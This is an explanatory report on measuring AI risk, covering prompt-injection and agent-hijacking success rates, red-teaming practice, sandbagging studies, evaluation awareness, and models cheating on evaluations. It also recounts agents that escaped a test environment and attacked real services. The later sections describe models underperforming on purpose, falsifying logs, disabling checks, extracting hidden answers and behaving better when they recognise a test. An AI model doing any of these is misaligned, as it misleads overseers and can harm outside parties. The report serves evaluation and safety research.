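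One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined reported success rates of 89 per cent for a new attack method and 31 per cent for an older one. But the new method collected 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising, while the older method collected one. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. These figures therefore don't show that the new method is better, although it might be.

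Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, without any special method, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 specialised methods in an earlier study had scored 88 per cent on the same model, though with a different judge. A new method therefore needs to outperform simple repetition to count as an advance.

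The second condition is measurement validity, meaning the rates must accurately measure the intended probabilities. Poorly chosen goals can violate this condition. The 160 requests were supposed to violate companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, so a model that answers the other nine isn't necessarily unsafe.

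Errors by the judge can also break it. If the true success rate is *α*, the expected measured rate is

TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50 per cent and a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on each. The measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent. This happens if the judge's TPR and FPR are 76 and 16 per cent on the first system, and 90 and 30 per cent on the second. An evaluator who reports only the judge's overall accuracy would miss the problem.

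Judge errors matter even more when successes are rare. If 1 per cent of attempts truly succeed, and the judge correctly flags 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the failures, the measured success rate is 2.9 per cent and about two thirds of the apparent successes are false positives. For the most resistant models, human reviewers should probably read every apparent success.

Some comparisons come reasonably close to meeting both conditions. In the competition, every model faced the same judges, most faced the same scenarios, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they could put more effort into some models than others. The follow-up removed that difference by trying 2,679 successful attacks on every model that could handle them. Together, the results give stronger evidence about which model is most resistant than about which is least. Opus 4.5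 was the most resistant in both tests, and only 2.5 per cent of attacks succeeded against it in the follow-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in the competition, but its attack success rate in the follow-up was 45 per cent, lower than Qwen3 VL's 53 and Nova 1 Premier's 51.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts, each with the same chance *p* of success, and all of them fail. The 3/*n* rule from the bank's field test puts the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* at about 1 per cent. The rule approximates the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

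(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^300). So even if a red team makes 300 attempts without success, an equally persistent attacker could still be very likely to break the system.

Such an attacker's chance may be much lower than 95 per cent, because 1 per cent is only the upper bound on the true rate. After 300 failures, someone who initially considered every value of *p* equally likely would put the chance of at least one success in the next 300 attempts at about 50 per cent.

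An attacker who makes 300 attempts has less than a 5 per cent chance of success only if *p* is below about 0.017 per cent. To establish that, the testers would need roughly 17,500 attempts without a success, about 58 times as many as the attacker makes.

Anthropic reported in July 2026 that no prompt injection attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 working in a web browser with its strongest safeguards switched on. The test covered 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, goes further than this evidence. If the ten attempts at a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, it is safer to count 129 trials, which gives an upper bound of 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios. Counting all 1,290 attempts as independent would give 0.23 per cent. Neither bound covers kinds of attack that the testers didn't include. In *Anthropic’s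 Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) concludes more cautiously that preventing such attacks in general is impossible but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

Which attacks testers choose can matter more than how many they try. In the follow-up to the competition, none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A team that used only those attacks would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score, although 44 other attacks had beaten it. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models.

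### Attackers who retry and adapt

The calculations above assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Published results show that this is far from true. The next table compares the measured success rate for repeated attempts with the rate these assumptions predict from single attempts. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic.

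| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted chance of at least one success | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

The measured rates are all lower than predicted, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If half the scenarios had a 10 per cent success rate and the other half were impossible, the average would be 5 per cent. After 100 attempts at each, an attacker would have succeeded at least once in about half of them, whereas a uniform 5 per cent rate would predict 99 per cent. The average also understates the risk to a company facing one of the vulnerable scenarios.

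Adaptation has the opposite effect. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, and one who finds an attack that works can use it again. In the competition, successes against several models began to accumulate faster after thousands of attempts, possibly because participants were reusing effective attacks they had found. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A red team that stopped before anyone discovered such an attack could report a success rate that was accurate for its own attempts but far too low for later ones.

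Tests can also make attacks easier than they are in practice. Participants in the competition could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against treating them as measures of security in real use. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

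### NIST's agent-hijacking tests

In January 2025, NIST published CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an early demonstration of how much adaptation matters. It describes tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agent hijacking is prompt injection that causes an agent to do something harmful.

CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task from a user and comes across data containing an attack. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

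The model resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of these attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks specifically for this model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks they had held back. The model was the same in both tests, so an evaluator with only the old attacks would have seriously underestimated the risk. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the target.

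Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57 per cent with one attempt to 80 per cent with 25. CAISI concludes that evaluators should allow several attempts wherever a real attacker could easily make them.

It also recommends reporting each harmful task separately, because an average treats them all as equally important. One of the five tasks was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and another was downloading and running a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. The malicious program deserved attention first because it had serious consequences and a high success rate. A long task that ended in a ransom demand also needed attention, although attacks that steal large amounts of data succeeded less often.

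CAISI also concluded that shared test frameworks need maintenance. Its staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding tasks for three serious risks the framework hadn't covered: running an attacker's code, stealing data in bulk and sending deceptive emails automatically. The agent frequently followed the malicious instructions in all three kinds of task.

The model is now old, and newer ones resist attacks much better, but their scores also depend on how well the attacks were adapted to them. In Anthropic's coding test, 0.56 per cent of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 7.03 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The automated attacker had practised on an earlier set of models before the test on Opus 5. If that set included Opus 4.8, part of the apparent improvement may come from attacks that suited the older model better. Anthropic was still setting up a programme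 that would pay people to attack Opus 5 directly, which would be a better test.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions because participants keep looking for new attacks as models become resistant to the old ones.

### The charge of "security theater"

A single red-team exercise can be informative about particular attacks but still be a poor basis for calling a model safe. Feffer and colleagues, who used the phrase "security theater" in their criticism of red teaming, reviewed six exercises and 104 research papers and found little agreement about what red teaming is for, how to do it or what to report.

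Effort varied widely. Crowdworkers typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the six cases involved six or seven months of red teaming before release. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as leaking private data. The assumed attackers ranged from people who could only send prompts to people who could tamper with a model's training. A statement that a model was red teamed could therefore describe almost any level of scrutiny.

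All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision against release, and it was often hard to tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. Feffer and colleagues worry that red teaming could become a stamp of approval. They want reports to include at least the resources used, whether the exercise met criteria set beforehand, what the developer did in response, and any other relevant evaluations.

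Disclosure has improved since 2024, at least for prompt injection. Anthropic's report on Opus 5 gives success rates by attempt and by scenario, and states how many attempts the attacker had. It also compares results with and without extra safeguards, which reduced the share of successful attempts in the coding test from 0.56 to 0.18 per cent, and the number of vulnerable scenarios from 13 to 4 out of 40. This comparison meets much of the demand for evidence about fixes. The tables don't show how many hours people worked or what the testing cost.

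In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disclose about prompt injection and found that the disclosures differed in ways that make quick comparisons unreliable. The document formats also differ, since Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards while Google splits its information between a model card and a separate safety report. Detailed disclosure by one company therefore doesn't let a buyer rank all four.

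Official guidance was also still developing in 2026. NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, and the International Network's July guide excludes red teaming. In January, CAISI asked for comments on the security of AI agents, including how to measure it, to inform possible guidelines (Federal Register, 2026). The criticism by Feffer and colleagues is now too harsh for the best disclosures, but it still applies to any claim that a system is generally safe merely because it was red-teamed.

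### Red teaming as discovery

Defenders of red teaming can reply that it is meant to discover problems, so it is unfair to fault it for not estimating how common they are. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and do not criticise exercises that serve as an "existence proof" or uncover problems nobody had anticipated. Feffer and colleagues also concede that in all six of their cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

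The reply is convincing as long as the developer is consistent. A team looking for new weaknesses should drop an approach once it stops producing anything new and concentrate on whatever looks promising. Its attempts are therefore a biased sample, and the share that succeed is almost meaningless as a measure of how often the system fails. The developer can report what it found and fixed, but can't also cite the low number of findings as evidence that failures are rare. Under Measure 1.1, the frequency of the failure would still belong on the list of unmeasured risks unless another test had measured it.

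An organisation can still judge a red team's discovery work by measures such as how many distinct weaknesses the team found and whether outsiders later found serious ones it had missed. If two teams work separately, the organisation can also roughly estimate how many weaknesses remain, using a method ecologists use to count fish. If one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 4 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. The teams have found 18 between them, so about 12 remain. The method assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

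## When the model's own behaviour distorts the test

Evaluators who use benchmarks and red teaming usually assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Sandbagging, evaluation awareness and cheating can each make this assumption false. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, which makes a model look less capable than it is. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make the model look safer than it is in ordinary use. Cheating usually raises a score without showing the skill evaluators wanted to measure.

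These problems affect human testers as much as automated benchmarks. If a biologist asks a sandbagging model why an experiment failed and gets a vague answer, she may conclude that the model can't explain the failure.

### Underperforming on instruction

The simplest way to find out whether models can sandbag is to tell them to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and then told the models to aim for a particular accuracy. For example, if a model normally scores 85 per cent but gets about 50 when told to aim for 50, it must know many of the answers it gets wrong. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to sandbag, and several closed models showed a marked tendency to do so.

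This is evidence that a model can lower its score on request, but the model may never do so otherwise. The ability matters to evaluators who suspect a developer of dishonesty, because the developer could hide an instruction to score lower in the version it submits for testing.

### Underperforming without an instruction

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports a test of whether OpenAI's o3 would sandbag without being told to do badly or given a goal. The model had to answer a set of questions, and learned that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. The released version sandbagged in 10.8 per cent of samples, compared with 1.7 per cent for a checkpoint from before its safety training.

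The test also had a reversed version, in which a score below the threshold would block deployment. During an earlier stage of training, the model's reasoning mentioned the evaluation increasingly often, but only in the version that rewarded a low score. This suggests that the incentive mattered more than the word "evaluation". Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 also sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal, and that goals in its standing instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was.

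In all these cases, the scenario gave the model a reason to do badly. The company with the biology benchmark therefore can't infer from the 10.8 per cent figure how often its model would sandbag on ordinary questions that mention no consequences. The models tested are also more than a year old.

*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a design that comes closer to the company's situation. The model answers harmless questions twice, once without a label and once with a label presenting them as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. The comparison uses only questions that the model got right without the label. This selection could create a false alarm. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, it will get about a fifth of the selected questions wrong the second time even if the label does not change its behaviour. Evaluators could allow for this by also repeating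 the questions without the label.

### Catching a sandbagging model

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested detection methods in a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks.

The red team had trained two of the five models to sandbag by doing badly unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, each of these models had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task. Since the password gave no help with the task, the gain showed that the model already had the ability. The other three models were harmless, but the red team could give any model odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

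| Phase | Methods available to the blue team | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading transcripts, trying different prompts, and probes that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | The same methods, plus further training of the models | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the blue team missed one sandbagging model and accused all three harmless ones. Random guessing would classify 2.5 models correctly on average. Transcripts and prompts were of little help because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, which made their mistakes look natural. The probes were more useful but also reacted to the models' odd habits. A later overview in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites similar problems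 with probes, which vary between models and transfer poorly from one type of deception to another.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the test, the sandbagging models performed at full strength. However, some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters little when testing for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators mainly need to know what the model can do, not why it underperformed. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now.

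Evaluators can do this only if they can fine-tune the model and have a correct answer for each kind of task. Training on other tasks, where the model wasn't sandbagging, did not work. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags for reasons of its own. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and there was only one blue team, so the contest doesn't give a general detection rate.

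### Measuring evaluation awareness

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The most common measure of evaluation awareness is the share of runs in which this reasoning refers to a test. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) reported this share for a joint study with OpenAI. The study's main purpose was to see whether training could stop models from taking covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task.

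Across 26 tests, the training reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the share of samples in which o3 explicitly reasoned about being in a test rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent, so o3 may partly have learned to behave well when it recognised a test.

The researchers then compared early and late checkpoints from an experimental training run aimed only at capabilities. On alignment tests, which look for misconduct, the share of samples with explicit evaluation awareness rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent, although the run included no safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that explicit awareness stayed at zero on capability tests throughout the run. Broader reasoning about graders and oversight increased on both types of test.

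A low rate of written reasoning about being tested can be misleading, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. In one test, o3 recorded measurements above a permitted limit and could falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of the capabilities run and release, its rate of misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and its rate of reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had just stopped writing such thoughts down.

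Anthropic has tried to address this by also examining the model's internal activity. For the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appeared to affect a concrete choice. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 20.6 per cent from the earlier study, which counted only written reasoning.

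Other developers' models show the same behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI has written that its models get better at detecting tests with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Models can detect a test from clues such as artificial data and inconsistent replies from simulated tools, so a new generation may detect tests that the previous one did not.

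### When a model notices the test and behaves well

Suppose auditors run 1,000 tests of a model. It appears to recognise 430 of them as tests, and misbehaves in none of those. It misbehaves in 12 of the other 570. The misbehaviour rate is 1.2 per cent across all the tests, but 2.1 per cent across those the model did not appear to recognise.

The higher figure could be too high or too low as an estimate for ordinary use. The scenarios that were recognisable as tests may have been the most extreme ones, where the model would have behaved differently anyway. The model may also have recognised the test in some of the 570 runs without anyone detecting it. The auditors can conclude only that the 430 clean runs are weak evidence of how the model behaves outside a test, not that the model was pretending.

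To learn more, evaluators have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. The joint study did this by editing o3's reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), covert actions became more common when researchers removed references to a test and less common when they added them, so in that case awareness did make the model look safer.

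peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simpler version on a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Adding one line to say that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. Fable 5.1's rate barely moved, from 57 to 53. The author calls this work of a couple of days very tentative, and the comparison used a single task, but it is cheap enough for most evaluators to copy.

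However, awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared whether six models respected warnings they came across during long tasks, both in a safety test and in similar real cases from anonymised logs of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They also mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

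This is probably because the models often guessed the purpose of the test wrongly. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions. In the second case, they may have treated a genuine warning as a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen varied the prompt, they found that telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the right objective raised the score substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered it substantially.

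The match between test and real cases was approximate, and six models from one developer is a small sample. Still, the result is a good reason not to adjust every safety score downwards just because the model noticed the test. It also supports cheema's complaint that Anthropic's system card reports how common test awareness was in Mythos 5.2 but gives little information about the direction or size of its effect.

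### Cheating on agent evaluations

Agents can run programs and sometimes search the internet, which gives them more opportunities to cheat than models that only answer questions. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how evaluators implemented it. An agent can look up the solution, which they call solution contamination, or satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the intended task, which they call grader gaming. Unlike training-data contamination, solution contamination can affect even a benchmark newer than the model.

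The definition depends on what the evaluator intended, not on whether the model knew it was breaking a rule. CAISI's *Background* explains that an unintended solution spoils the measurement either way. In one coding task, for example, a model had to repair a program that failed an internal check, and it passed by switching off the check.

CAISI searched its old evaluation logs for cases of models cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that three language models reviewed each transcript using a list of known tricks, examples and the intended solution, and that people confirmed the successful cases.

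| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of logs in which cheating produced the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Looking up solutions | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looking up newer code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Getting round the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacks on known flaws) | Causing the required effect without using the flaw | 4.8% |

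These shares are small, but they are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cases. CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common. For instance, every model it checked tried to guess the secret string in at least one Cybench puzzle, though none succeeded. Cheating can also affect comparisons between models. Only GPT-5 and o3 solved Cybench puzzles by looking up answers, so the benchmark slightly favoured them over the other models. The effect can be larger in other tests. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15 per cent.

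CAISI has since started running its coding evaluations entirely offline, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, but agents in cyber evaluations can install software and visit approved sites. CAISI has also rewritten its instructions. The old rules for CVE-Bench banned looking up any further details about a flaw, which seemed to rule out legitimate research. The new ones let agents inspect the target's source code but not look for a ready-made attack. CAISI advises evaluators to enforce such rules in the scoring too, so that a model can't gain by ignoring them.

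### One model, three estimates

A model can cheat so often that evaluators can't get a usable score. This happened in June 2026, when METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this isn't how long the model can run without a break.

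METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. It then fits a curve that relates success to task length. A simple form is

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person would need, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success.

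METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended mainly on how METR treated runs in which it detected cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Implied assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
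| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done these tasks honestly |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are representative |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Cheating shows the same ability as honest work |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. Without cheating, it succeeds twice and fails three times, and it cheats in the other five attempts. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 40 per cent (two out of five) if METR discards those runs, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon would be below 16 hours at the first two rates and above 16 hours at the third.

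None of the three assumptions is convincing. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly, so the lowest estimate may be too low. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

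METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, so the conclusion depends partly on the developer's own evidence. OpenAI also had the right to approve the report before publication, although METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions.

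METR found the open cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported the misconduct. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, evaluators can't tell whether this has happened by testing a finished model from outside, because they would need access to the developer's internal systems.

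### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal cyber evaluation and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that the company recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the agents, and that the campaign affected four accounts on four outside services. METR's investigation in August found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked. An apparent attempt to game a score therefore harmed a company that had no part in the test.

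Other cases involved outside evaluators. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three in which its models had reached real systems. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test by the firm Irregular. The model had internet access, although its instructions said it did not, and the name of an invented target matched a real site. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to a fault in a single test scenario. In the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, the agents got out of an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate.

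In response, Irregular fixed the fault, notified those affected and began work on rechecking its environments, documenting how it sets them up and sharing forensic evidence. A written rule that an agent must stay offline is not enough, so evaluators need to check before each run that the environment actually blocks internet access and that the names of invented targets don't belong to anyone.

Monitoring has to cover far more runs than people can read. Someone who checked 500 of Anthropic's 141,000 runs at random would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of finding any of the three cases. Evaluators can't rely on the victims to notice either, since two of the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. SC Media's commentary recommends that evaluators record each run's configuration, so that a customer can find out months later whether a fault affected its test.

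Developers also paused work while they made changes. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models. After another agent got past internet controls in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause that included tool-use evaluations of its most capable models. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the incidents.

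Outside evaluators are getting more access too. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will spend four months investigating, among other things, whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. This could help distinguish honest models from those that have learned to hide misconduct. But thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised. Apollo also can't publish findings based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently.

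Stricter isolation can make evaluation awareness worse. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the Hugging Face breach strengthened calls for test environments that are more realistic and harder to manipulate. These aims conflict because missing websites and simulated tools are clues that a model is in a test. The company with the four risks could accept an artificial environment when testing whether its model can attack a hospital network, where containment matters most. To find out whether the model hides its actions, it would do better to monitor the model's ordinary work inside the company, with limits on what the model can reach.

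## From test results to a risk estimate and a release decision

Suppose the company with the four risks has a benchmark score it can trust, with its model solving 40 of 100 hacking puzzles without cheating or holding back. That score describes the model, but the harm to hospitals also depends on how many gangs attack them and how often, what else those gangs need, whether the model's safeguards stop them, and how much damage a successful attack does.

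### Five factors and an invented example

A simple way to combine these is to multiply them:

added harm per year = gangs × attacks per gang × share of attacks that get past the safeguards × rise in the chance of success × damage per successful attack.

All the values in this table are invented.

| Factor | Value | Evidence about it |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs that attack hospitals | 50 | Police and intelligence records |
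| Attacks per gang per year | 20 | Police and intelligence records |
| Share of attacks in which the gang gets past the safeguards | 25% | Red teaming of the finished service |
| Rise in the chance of success with the model's help | 3 points, from 2% to 5% | Benchmarks, expert red teaming and uplift trials |
| Damage per successful attack | $5 million | Insurance claims and past incidents |

The gangs make 1,000 attacks a year, and the model helps with 250 of them. Raising the success rate of those 250 by 3 percentage points adds 7.5 successful attacks and $37.5 million of harm a year.

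The benchmark helps estimate only part of one of the five factors, because a gang also has to do things that the puzzles don't test, such as collecting the ransom. Red teaming helps estimate two factors, because experts can probe the model's abilities and a separate exercise can attack its safeguards. Neither method provides information about the number of gangs, how often they attack or the cost of an attack.

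A more capable model can therefore pose less risk. Suppose a second model raises the chance of success by 6 percentage points, compared with 3 for the first, but only 5 per cent of attacks get past its safeguards. The added harm is $15 million, less than half that of the first model. If criminals stole both models and removed the safeguards, the second would add $300 million in harm and the first $150 million.

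The formula also assumes that gangs attack no more often than before. If the first model let them make twice as many attacks whenever they got past its safeguards, its added harm would rise from $37.5 million to $100 million, with no change in its benchmark score.

If each of the five factors could be half or double its stated value, and the errors were independent, the product would be uncertain by a factor of about 2^√5, or 4.7. The $37.5 million estimate would then range from roughly $8 million to $177 million.

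### Asking experts what a score means

The rise in the chance of success is the hardest value to estimate, because little data links benchmark scores to real attacks. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts to estimate this rise for one step of an attack. In their scenario, a criminal group has used targeted emails to get into a large American company's systems and now has to create and deploy malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without a language model at 25 per cent.

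The experts saw five hacking puzzles from Cybench, which records how long the fastest human team took on each. For each puzzle, they assumed it was the hardest the model could solve and estimated the group's chance of success with that model. They read each other's answers, talked for five minutes and revised their estimates. The experts worked in two separate panels with the same material. The table gives the range of revised estimates for the three easiest puzzles.

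| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |

On the fourth puzzle, which took the fastest team about four hours, the remaining members of group A all answered 55 or 60 per cent. Overall, Murray and colleagues report a 30 to 35 per cent chance of success with early 2025 models, and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The second range is 1.6 to 2.6 times the baseline. If nothing else changed, expected harm would rise in the same proportion.

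The groups disagreed about what a model's success on the puzzles means. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B replied that real malware development involves many connected problems, and that using a model well is itself a rare skill. Another puzzle score could not settle this disagreement, so Murray and colleagues argue that the field needs tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift studies, more than it needs additional puzzles.

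The figures could easily have been different. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle and saw them in order of difficulty, which some felt had raised their estimates. They weren't sure whether "can solve" meant solving a puzzle once or reliably, or how well the company defended itself. After the discussion, one expert lowered their estimate for the first puzzle from 75 to 30 per cent. Murray and colleagues excluded two people who had misread the question, which left five for the harder puzzles. With so few people, the gap between the groups may partly reflect who happened to be in which discussion.

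### Nine models of cyberattacks

The same research group, based mainly at the organisation SaferAI, later built complete risk models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable institutions. The model for each scenario multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

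An attack's chance of success is itself the product of the chances of its steps, because the attack fails if any necessary step fails. With five steps that each succeed 60 per cent of the time once the previous one has succeeded, the attack succeeds about 7.8 per cent of the time. A model that raises one step to 90 per cent raises the total to about 11.7 per cent, an increase of half. If that step had already succeeded 90 per cent of the time, even a model that made it certain to succeed would have raised the total by only a ninth.

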